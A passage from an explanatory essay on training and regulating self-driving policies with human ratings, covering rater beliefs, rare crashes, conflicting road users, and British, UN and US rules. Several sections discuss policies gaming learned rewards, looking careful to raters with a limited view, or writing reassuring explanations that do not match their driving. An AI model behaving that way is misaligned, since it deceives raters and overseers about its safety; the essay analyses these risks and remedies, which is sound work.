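Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the looser limits do little harm, but collisions more than tripled under them. Part of that increase comes from removing an unrealistic advantage, because the policy without limits could switch from full braking to full acceleration in a tenth of a second. The further rise under the tighter limits can't be explained this way, since human drivers do brake and steer harder than those limits allow. The researchers attribute that rise to the restrictions on braking and acceleration. They suggest looser limits for developers who want a wider safety margin, but a car could also keep the tighter limits for ordinary driving and suspend them in an emergency.

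With fixed limits, the vehicle needs no emotion sensor or record of the passenger's driving, and it can't wrongly treat her silence as satisfaction. But it applies the same limits to a passenger who enjoys brisk cornering and one who is about to be sick. The two approaches can be combined, so that the vehicle uses a learned style to choose among the actions that the limits allow.

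## How ratings can mislead the policy trained on them

Training on ratings treats a higher-rated trajectory as better driving. This can be wrong even when every rater is careful and honest. A rater may overestimate the car because she has never seen it fail, and passengers and pedestrians may want different things from the same stop. Training can also raise a score in ways nobody intended.

### What raters believe about the car

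Suppose a rater compares a video of the car overtaking a slow vehicle without trouble with one of it staying behind. If she thinks the car drives well, she will expect overtaking to save time at little risk. But if she thinks it often misjudges gaps, she may not want it to learn to overtake, even though this attempt succeeded.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose a preference model that includes such beliefs. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each clip the score

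*s*(clip) = α Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> [*Q*<sub>belief</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) − *V*<sub>belief</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*)]

*Q*<sub>belief</sub> is an action value, as in the formula for critical states, but it is calculated for a car that will drive only as well as the rater believes it can. *V*<sub>belief</sub> is the value she expects if the car also chooses the present action in its usual way. The constant α sets how consistent her choices are, and γ gives later actions less weight. In earlier models, raters judge only what happens in the clip, or they expect perfect driving after it.

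In an invented example, a successful overtake is worth 10, a failed one −90, and staying behind 4. A rater who thinks the car fails once in 100 attempts expects overtaking to be worth 9 on average and prefers it, while one who thinks it fails once in ten expects 0 and prefers staying behind. Raters prefer overtaking only if they think the failure rate is below 6%. If the car really fails once in ten attempts, a policy trained on the first rater's preference will overtake and earn 0 on average, when staying behind would have earned 4.

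Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent moving through a grid of 49 squares. Reaching the goal earned 200 points, and stepping off a cliff lost 200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the rater's assumption about how often this happened could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Rater's assumption | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
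|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception was 10% random moves, where a rater who wrongly assumed perfect control produced a better agent than one who knew the true rate. With 30%, the correct assumption was only slightly better than assuming perfect control, and the confidence intervals overlap. The benefit of accurate beliefs was clearest for the agents that made the most random moves. When raters assumed too few random moves, these agents learned to walk beside the cliff and often fell off.

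The researchers then tested whether people's beliefs affect their choices. One group of the 259 participants first watched a video of a simulated car obeying the law and overtaking successfully, another saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair had faster driving that would be dangerous if the car carried it out badly.

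After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight to leave three groups of 46. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have answered more cautiously than the other person than to have answered less cautiously.

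The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so we can't tell whether the crash made people more cautious or the good driving made them bolder. The attention checks came after the videos and removed 44% of participants. If the crash video affected who passed, the groups may no longer have been comparable. The crash may also have reminded people of danger in general. To check whether it had changed beliefs about the car, the researchers asked which skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's replies as less favourable. But they had told GPT-4 to look for safety concerns, which a general worry about driving would also produce.

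Dandekar and colleagues did not train a policy on the participants' choices, but *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives some idea of how much preferences can affect one. In a racing task, policies attempted far more overtaking when their rewards were learned from aggressive preferences than from timid ones. The learned reward also depended on the method used. One method set the collision penalty at 2.4, and the cross-entropy method set it at 0.8.

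To correct raters' beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about the car's known limits, or showing them drives by the current policy between rounds of rating. They call this truthful calibration if the drives are representative of the policy. Selecting drives to steer the ratings, for instance by hiding failures, is manipulation. By that standard, showing raters a reel of atypical crashes would also be manipulation, even if the developer only wanted more cautious ratings.

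The experiment shows that a video can change people's choices, but not that representative videos lead to a better policy. Representative videos also pose a practical difficulty, because a representative sample of drives by a fairly good policy will probably contain no crashes.

### Trust compared with engineers' ratings

Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, compared users' trust in an automated car with its engineers' opinions of it. Three engineers who were developing an automated Renault Twizy for a Dutch university campus looked at drawings of nine urban situations and rated from 1 to 5 how reliably the finished car would handle each. Sixty-two students and employees of the University of Twente then approached the same situations in a simulator, which paused just before each one so they could rate from 1 to 5 how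 sure they were that the car could handle it.

| Situation | Users' median | Engineers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian at a crossing | 3 | 4 |
| Roadblock requiring a U-turn | 3 | 4 |
| Junction with a crossing truck | 4 | 3 |
| Hill with possible oncoming traffic | 5 | 4 |
| Roundabout | 4 | 4 |

The first five differences were statistically significant. In the three situations not shown, both medians were 4. If a developer rewarded the car for users' trust, training would discourage it from passing the bus and encourage it to enter the junction, where the engineers were concerned about detecting the truck.

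The engineers' ratings are judgements of a car whose actual reliability nobody knew, because it was not ready for road tests. With only three engineers, the medians can also hide serious disagreement. At the roundabout, a median of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.7 imply ratings of 1, 4 and 5, where a 1 meant that the car could not handle the situation safely. The study still counts users' trust there as in line with the engineers' assessment.

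Users' general trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7 during the session (p = 0.019), apparently just from watching the car drive uneventfully on a motorway and along empty streets. They had not seen it handle any of the nine situations.

Walker and colleagues recommend a more defensive driving style for first-time users, a display of what the car has detected, and continuous feedback on how well it is performing, but they did not test these remedies. A more defensive style might raise trust everywhere, including at the junction, where trust was already too high. Feedback has better support. In a 2013 simulator study they cite, Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers a row of bars indicating how able the car was to keep driving itself. Those drivers trusted the car less and watched the road less than drivers without the bars, but took over faster when they had to.

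### Uneventful rides and rare crashes

Even a passenger who pays close attention learns very little about crash risk from ordinary rides. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, cite a policy called Gigaflow that drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Suppose one car has an incident every 3 million km and another has one every 300,000 km. A passenger who doesn't know which car she is in starts at 50% for each. After *d* kilometres without an incident, the odds that she is in the safer car are

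exp(*d* × (1/300,000 − 1/3,000,000))

| Rides of 10 km without an incident | Chance of this in the safer car | Chance in the other car | Probability that it is the safer car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 50.7% |
| 10,000 | 96.7% | 71.7% | 57.4% |
| 100,000 | 71.7% | 3.6% | 95.3% |

One of the cars is ten times as dangerous, yet a thousand uneventful rides barely change the odds that a passenger is riding in it. No passenger will take 100,000 rides. An operator could pool that many, but it would learn about safety by counting incidents rather than from the ratings.

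The average rating is also insensitive to crashes because they are so rare. Suppose passengers rate an ordinary ride 6 out of 7 and a ride with a crash 1. If one car crashes in one ride out of 30,000 and a safer car in one out of 300,000, the first car's average rating is lower by only 5 × (1/30,000 − 1/300,000), or 0.00015 points. Smoother braking that raised every rating by 0.1 would have more than 600 times as large an effect. Training that rewards only the average rating would therefore favor a policy that brakes slightly more smoothly, even if it crashes ten times as often.

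Near-misses are more common than crashes and would provide more information, but passengers don't notice all of them. Developers can learn more from each rating about how the car handles rare events by staging them in a simulator or, as Waymo does, selecting them from recordings. They still need driving records to know how often the car meets such events. They should therefore include incident rates separately in training and testing, and not expect ratings to reflect them.

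### When passengers and pedestrians disagree

Passengers and pedestrians can see a manoeuvre equally well and still want different things. In this example, which uses invented ratings out of 7, a pedestrian is on a crossing and the car can slow a little and pass close behind her, stop gently, or brake early and firmly.

| Manoeuvre | Passengers | Pedestrians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close behind her | 6.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
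| Gentle stop | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Early, firm braking | 3.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Passing close behind the pedestrian has the highest average rating because passengers like not having to stop, even though pedestrians find it threatening. If the developer pooled individual ratings instead of averaging the two groups, the result would favour passengers even more, because they can rate a ride in an app, while pedestrians usually have no way to submit a rating.

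A developer could give pedestrians' ratings more weight. Passing close behind the pedestrian still scores highest if that weight is below 53%, and early braking scores highest if it is above. The gentle stop doesn't score highest at any weight, although it is the only option that neither group rates below 4. A weighted sum can rank a compromise like this too low because a high rating from one group can make up for a low rating from the other.

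Requiring each group's rating to reach a minimum prevents that. With a minimum of 4, only the gentle stop passes. But the developer has to choose the minimum, and at 4.5 no manoeuvre would pass. The car would then need a fallback, such as the manoeuvre for which the lower of the two groups' ratings is highest, which here is again the gentle stop. Using the same minimum for both groups also requires that a 4 mean the same to each. Standardising each person's ratings would not help, because it removes the absolute level that the minimum checks.

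The remaining method is a priority order, as in a rulebook. If pedestrians come first, the method selects early braking, which they rate 5.4. Passengers' ratings then matter only in a tie, so an even harsher stop rated 5.5 by pedestrians and 1.5 by passengers would replace early braking for a gain of 0.1. If pedestrians had priority only until their rating reached 4, and passengers' ratings then decided the choice, the method would select the gentle stop.

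For a car in traffic, setting a minimum for pedestrians' ratings and then following passengers' preferences seems the most defensible of these methods, since pedestrians bear most of the risk and did not choose the ride. The minimum should be used alongside physical safety limits, because pedestrians can give high ratings to a car that has not detected them.

In a simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), software controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys on average but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. The software learned to stop a car on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then flowed quickly because nobody was merging, while the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely. The reward was a formula rather than a set of ratings, but averaging ratings can hide one group's loss in the same way. A minimum standard for cars on the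 slip road would have ruled this solution out.

### Raising the score without driving better

A reward model may accurately predict people's ratings of the drives they rated and still be a poor target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the learned reward is only a proxy for what people value, and that optimisation can move the policy towards behaviour for which the two differ. Random errors alone can cause some of this. If errors in the predicted ratings vary as much as the true ratings do, and both follow a normal distribution, a plan with a predicted rating 2 points above average will have a true rating only 1 point above average, on average. Training that searches harder for high predicted ratings selects more strongly for such errors.

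Raters' limited view adds systematic errors. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. If the policy that earns the best ratings is not truly the best policy, it must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy earns better ratings while raters overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy performs worse in reality but reduces how much raters underestimate it.

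Neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification requires any intention to deceive. Suppose raters watch only the view ahead. A policy could raise its ratings by slowing conspicuously at every crossing, even if it pulled in too close in front of a cyclist it had just passed, whom the raters could no longer see. This would be deceptive inflation, because the car looks more careful than it is. If the car instead lost time by coming to a complete stop for everyone near the kerb, just to show viewers it had noticed them, that would be overjustification.

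Ratings can also train a car to stop hesitating when hesitation is justified. Suppose the car can't tell whether an object at the roadside is a bag or a child about to step out. Under Waymo's scoring rules, braking for a bag might score 8 and driving past it 10. If the object is a child, braking scores 10 and driving on scores the minimum of 4. When the probability of a child is *q*, braking scores 8 + 2*q* on average and driving on scores 10 − 6*q*, so driving on has the higher average whenever *q* is below 25%.

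This assumes that raters judge by what the object turned out to be, which they can see in the replay. Waymo also selects difficult scenes, so real hazards should be more common in its training data than on the road, which would make the policy more cautious. Asking raters to judge only from what the car could detect at the time would address the problem more directly, but they would miss errors that the replay reveals.

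Changing the wording of explanations is an easier way to raise ratings. Kaufman and colleagues found that people's confidence in a car's driving depended on how the car explained it, even when the driving was identical. If training rewarded ratings of the whole experience, the policy could improve its score by writing more reassuring explanations without changing how it drives.

### What experiments with driving policies have shown

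The closest evidence from driving concerns explanations. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), researchers trained a small version of Nvidia's model with different combinations of rewards. Another AI model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. The researchers used a separate set of rules to check whether the planned path matched the explanation.

| Rewards used after imitation | Explanation grade | Text and path agree | Average path error | Close encounters |
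|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Explanation, agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Explanation, agreement, safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the explanation alone improved its grade by 45%, but the explanation then matched the path less often and the path error rose slightly, although close encounters with other road users fell. The training method also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which evidently did not prevent the loss of agreement. Adding a reward for agreement prevented that loss, but the same rules were used for both the reward and the measurement, so the score of 0.85 may overstate the agreement. Manalu and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they tested Alpamayo-R1, though they may have tested a different version.

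*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewarded the vehicle's path. An annotator compared explanations from Alpamayo models before and after this training in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, into driving models. The planned trajectories barely changed as long as the models had camera images or the car's recent motion. When text and driving are this loosely connected, rewarding one is unlikely to improve the other.

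As a remedy, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check whether an explanation fits the scene, is internally consistent and matches the path. The share of explanations that passed every check rose from 43.4% with a path reward alone to 61.4% with the critic's reward added, while the path error grew from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. The critic was least accurate at checking explanations against the scene, and the policy trained with it did worse on those checks than one trained with another AI judge, so the critic's weaknesses seem to have carried over into the policy. The researchers also acknowledge that a policy can pass every check while computing its path in a way its explanation doesn't describe.

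They then used image editing to add hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 scenes. The policy trained with the critic gave a suitable explanation and a matching path in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about two scenes, and both policies failed in more than 90% of the 66.

Other evidence comes from rewards that engineers wrote by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for automated driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. Sisask and colleagues penalised their simulated cars for crossing a red light's stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove round it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others arose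 because the test simulator defined a violation differently. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although its reward was apparently very similar, so a policy doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole.

Human raters would probably have caught the red-light trick, because a car in the oncoming lane is easy to see. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that relies on people spotting such faults. It trains a policy on a hand-written reward, then uses people's preferences to correct the reward. But people can correct only the faults they notice, so the method would not help with a manoeuvre that looks careful but isn't.

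None of these experiments shows a driving policy learning to look careful to human raters. The prediction that this will happen is based on the theory of raters with a limited view and on language models, which have learned to produce wordy or repetitive answers that a reward model scores highly but people judge poorly. Training on human ratings of driving has so far been brief and produced small gains, so the problem may not have had much chance to appear.

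One general precaution is to train the policy for the worst case instead of relying on a single reward, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does, using a motorway merging task like the one with the stopped car. Developers can also collect new ratings as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns from the policy's current behaviour. To detect over-optimisation, they could ask a separate group of raters, who see more camera views, to score the policy's drives at several stages of training. If the training reward kept rising while these raters' scores levelled off or fell, the developers should stop training and use an earlier version.

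## Ratings as evidence of lawful and acceptable driving

Developers could also give ratings to a regulator as evidence that a car drives acceptably. How much the ratings prove depends on the standard the car has to meet, because the same driving can meet one standard and fail another. Traffic law sets specific rules, such as speed limits. Two broader standards are that the car drives as a careful and competent human would, and that it does what other road users expect.

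| Driving | Specific traffic rules | Careful and competent driving | Other road users' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the speed limit in thick fog | Met | Not met | Probably not met |
| Rolling slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction | Not met | Disputed | Often met |
| Staying behind a cyclist for minutes because solid lines forbid overtaking | Met | Met | Drivers behind may expect it to overtake |

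Ratings are poor evidence that a car obeys specific rules. Instruments can measure whether the car stopped or exceeded a limit, whereas raters may not know the rule. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops with 84 people in Britain. Some of them acknowledged that many drivers are not up to date with the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road.

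Careful and competent driving is harder to measure. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls it the legal benchmark in Britain for whether a human is driving safely. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two mathematical models of how a careful and competent driver reacts to hazards. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison with real drivers in which one model generally reacted later than they did and the other earlier. A careful driver might well react earlier than most people, but a model that reacts later is hard to defend as a benchmark. Assessing driving against this standard therefore still takes human judgement, preferably from people trained to do it.

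Ratings are most useful for the last standard because they can directly record what road users expect. But "expect" has two meanings, which are easy to confuse in a rating.

### Drivership

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues separate these meanings in a framework they call Drivership. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo. Using terms from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, they define an empirical expectation as a belief that people will behave in a certain way, and a normative expectation as a belief that they ought to. For example, we expect some people to drive drunk, but we think they shouldn't. This gap can close. In a 2021 American survey, 98.8% of children under one were in a car seat, so almost all parents now do what people think they should.

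The framework adds furtherance expectations, which concern behaviour that could improve the road system. After a minor motorway collision, we might expect the other driver to flee but think that both should pull onto the hard shoulder. It may be even safer for both to leave at the next exit, if their cars can get there, and that could one day become the norm.

Drivership means meeting society's shared normative expectations as far as is feasible. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues illustrate feasibility with stopping distances. The average car needs 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, and a recent record is 86 feet. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a car to stop in 75 feet, but reasonable to expect it to stop in less than 175.

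The wording of a rating question determines which expectation it measures. "Did the car do what you expected?" measures empirical expectations, and "Did it do what it should have done?" measures normative ones. On a street where most drivers speed, a car that keeps to the limit might score badly on the first question and well on the second. A trust rating measures neither expectation, because it records whether a person would rely on the car.

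The same problem can affect automatic measures. Waymo researchers have modelled how much a manoeuvre surprises other road users, partly by comparing predicted and actual movement. If the predictions come from ordinary traffic, a full stop could count as surprising where most drivers roll through.

Drivership covers courtesy as well as safety, but safety takes priority. An unsafe manoeuvre always fails, however courteous it is, and a discourteous one can still pass if it is safe. Averaging courtesy and safety ratings would break this rule, because a high courtesy rating could offset a low safety rating.

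Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also warn that a well-meant expectation can do harm. If insurers charge more for hard braking, drivers may hesitate to brake hard even to avoid a collision. A regulator that set a minimum smoothness score could give developers the same incentive.

The framework also affects which collisions count against a developer. A risk can be reasonable even after a severe collision if the car drove properly, for instance when someone else caused the conflict. This is sensible, since no car can prevent every crash, but it gives whoever defines proper driving a large influence on the result. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues say that normative expectations have no single source and can come from laws, research, interviews or even casual conversations. That gives a developer considerable freedom to choose, which is a good reason for someone else to decide what the public expects.

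### The British standard

CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. The Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The transport secretary must also report each year on whether automated vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the statement.

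The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, published on 17 June. The first is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Automated vehicles must also be at least as safe overall as careful and competent human drivers, a standard the government regards as higher than that of the average driver. Under other principles, vehicles should behave in ways that road users understand and be considerate to those most at risk.

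The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament's Transport Committee, says the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

The consultation lists simulation, track tests and road tests as sources of evidence for authorisation. It does not mention passenger ratings, though the list is not exhaustive. The government decided against a numerical safety target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, and collision rates vary between types of road. A small fleet could collect thousands of ratings long before it had enough collision data, but the ratings would not show whether it met a target, because they barely reflect the risk of a crash.

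Officials do plan to use one kind of human judgement, that of driving examiners. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The agencies intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes and expect it to support authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

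The public has so far helped the government consider the "careful and competent" standard for automated vehicles, but not assess cars. Before the workshops, 38% of participants thought the standard was a reasonable benchmark, and afterwards 73% did. Support seems to have risen partly because the organisers explained that the standard was higher than average driving. This suggests that an explanation can considerably change people's judgements even when the cars stay the same.

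### The United Nations and the United States

The United Nations has drawn up two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation that countries can adopt into their own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved both, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June.

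But the UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation sets no single performance measure that every vehicle must meet. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, both drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests.

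The UN Regulation also uses the careful and competent driver as its general standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, for example by comparing the car with a model of a good driver or by assessing its behaviours. This flexibility seems to allow ratings as supporting evidence, but a manufacturer would have to show why the ratings were relevant.

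In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act when a vehicle has a safety defect. States write the traffic laws. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the proposed Global Technical Regulation, which would not bind American manufacturers unless the government adopted it. Public judgements can enter the federal system through owners' complaints, which can lead NHTSA to investigate a defect. However, owners' satisfaction is not evidence that a vehicle has no defect.

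California requires more than this. Under a 2022 state rule quoted by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, manufacturers must certify that their vehicles are designed to obey traffic law, except when breaking it is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. The exception does not cover breaking the law for comfort, punctuality or popularity.

### Explanations and recorded reasons

The British government considered making explainability one of its safety principles but left it out, along with passenger wellbeing, saying that other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with these subjects better. The researchers who ran the workshops, however, suggest that developers may have to provide evidence of how a system interprets a scene, predicts other people's behaviour and chooses a response, because participants wanted cars to show common sense and intuition.

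The UN drafts include data recording specifications, but the recorded data may not explain why a car acted as it did. For example, a log could show that the software detected a cyclist and that the car then braked, without showing that it braked because of the cyclist. A safety case explains why the manufacturer believes the whole system is safe, but not why a particular car stopped at a particular crossing.

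A passenger's rating of an explanation would not settle this either. Investigators would need enough recorded data to rerun the scene without the cyclist.

### When people prefer to break the rule

In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because of a rolling-stop function in its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. The function let a car go through an all-way stop junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Drivers could choose between driving profiles, and Tesla's description of the most assertive one mentioned rolling stops. Tesla disabled the function with a software update after discussions with NHTSA. A driver had to supervise the software, but the same conflict between what people prefer and what the law allows could arise with a driverless car.

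Suppose Tesla had shown 100 owners a full stop and a rolling stop, and 80 had preferred the rolling stop. The Bradley–Terry model would score the rolling stop ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than the full stop. Asking 10,000 owners would make the estimate more precise, but the law would still require the car to stop. A sample of owners would also leave out the people crossing the road, and it would be biased if it came from drivers who had chosen the assertive profile.

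The function's safety depended on the software correctly finding the junction empty, which a passenger enjoying a smooth ride can't verify. The best argument for the function is that a car at 5.6 mph can stop within about a metre once it brakes at 3.5 m/s², but that helps only if the software detects the person in front of the car. Besides the legal reason, the recall notice gave a safety reason, that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

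Tesla later introduced speed profiles that affect how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes. In October 2025 it added one called "Mad Max", which was faster than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said it was gathering information from Tesla and that the driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws. It did not say that the profile was unlawful. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into reports that cars using Tesla's driving software had run red lights or driven against the direction of traffic.

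Stopping at a stop sign is legally an easy case, because the rule is clear and obeying it delays the car by a few seconds. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles about a harder case. A car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines, which the car may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight. The passenger has an important meeting in 20 minutes and will be on time only if the car maintains its speed. The cyclist is travelling at half that speed, so each minute behind the cyclist makes the passenger half a minute late.

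Suryana and colleagues started from the idea that a vehicle's behaviour should respond to the human reasons that justify it. They sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, from moral principles to the details of steering and braking. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. The researchers propose letting a car depart from a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would undermine important values.

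This goes further than California's exception, which allows a departure only when safety requires it. That exception might cover moving around someone who had fallen into the road, but it would not cover overtaking to get the passenger to her meeting. The researchers found the experts, mostly academics, through their own contacts and recommendations. The experts' reasons can help decide what to ask the public but don't show what the public would accept.

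The British workshops suggest the public would also disagree. Some rural drivers expected automated cars to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and worried that obeying the rules rigidly would frustrate other drivers. Rural non-drivers wanted the car to follow the Highway Code very closely, although their list of expectations also allowed it to break the law to avoid an accident.

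### What would make a rating usable

If regulators controlled how developers collected and used ratings, a rating could serve as a compliance signal, a measurement that helps to show that driving meets a legal standard. Regulators would first have to define whose judgement the rating represents. Among the workshop participants, none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought that most human drivers were careful and competent, but most drivers in all three locations did. Whether a car passes could therefore depend on which group rates it. Motional's crowd consisted entirely of experienced drivers, so it could not represent pedestrians who don't drive. The workshop researchers recommend testing the wording of the British principles on a representative national sample, which would be a useful start but would not produce ratings of any car.

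The rated scenes must also represent the driving the car will do. Suppose 99% of a car's encounters are routine and 1% are difficult, and raters accept 98% of the routine ones but only 60% of the difficult ones. The car's overall acceptance rate is 97.6%. A developer who showed raters equal numbers of routine and difficult scenes, without adjusting for how often each occurs, would report 79%. One who left out the difficult scenes would report 98% and hide the car's main weakness. Regulators should therefore see the results for difficult scenes separately. Waymo's scenes were chosen because they are rare, so their scores can't be used as the overall rate. Under the British draft, comparisons with human drivers should use comparable locations and circumstances, and regulators could apply the same principle to ratings.

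The pass mark has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. It needs to specify both how many raters must accept a scene and what share of scenes must pass. The table shows how many randomly chosen scenes a regulator would need to be 95% confident that the car reaches a given share.

| Share of scenes that must be acceptable | Scenes needed if none fails | Scenes needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
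| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of attempts must be fixed too. A car that drives acceptably in exactly 95% of scenes has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 scenes without a failure. If its developer can try ten times with new scenes, the chance of passing at least once is 39%. The British draft has no such pass mark. Waymo set its minimum of 6 out of 10 for its own raters.

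Those raters apply Waymo's criteria, so their scores are not independent evidence. After the British workshops, 84 participants chose the type of evidence they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle was safe. Independent certification or audits came first with 35 votes, followed by real-world safety outcomes with 16. Experience from trials, including user feedback, received only 6, although some participants liked the idea of combined user reviews similar to Uber's star ratings. Participants explicitly distrusted information that came straight from manufacturers. Driving examiners are the closest we now have to independent raters, but their judgement remains independent only if the developer does not choose the scenes they see.

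California's rule and the first principle of the British draft already contain legal limits that no rating can override. A developer can build these limits into the software by ranking the law above preferences in a rulebook, so that ratings decide only between lawful manoeuvres. The exception for safety is harder to handle. If a developer claims that its car crossed a solid line to avoid a collision, an investigator has to be able to check the claim. High ratings for the manoeuvre would not help, but with a detailed enough recording, the investigator could replay the scene without the hazard and see whether the car still crossed the line.
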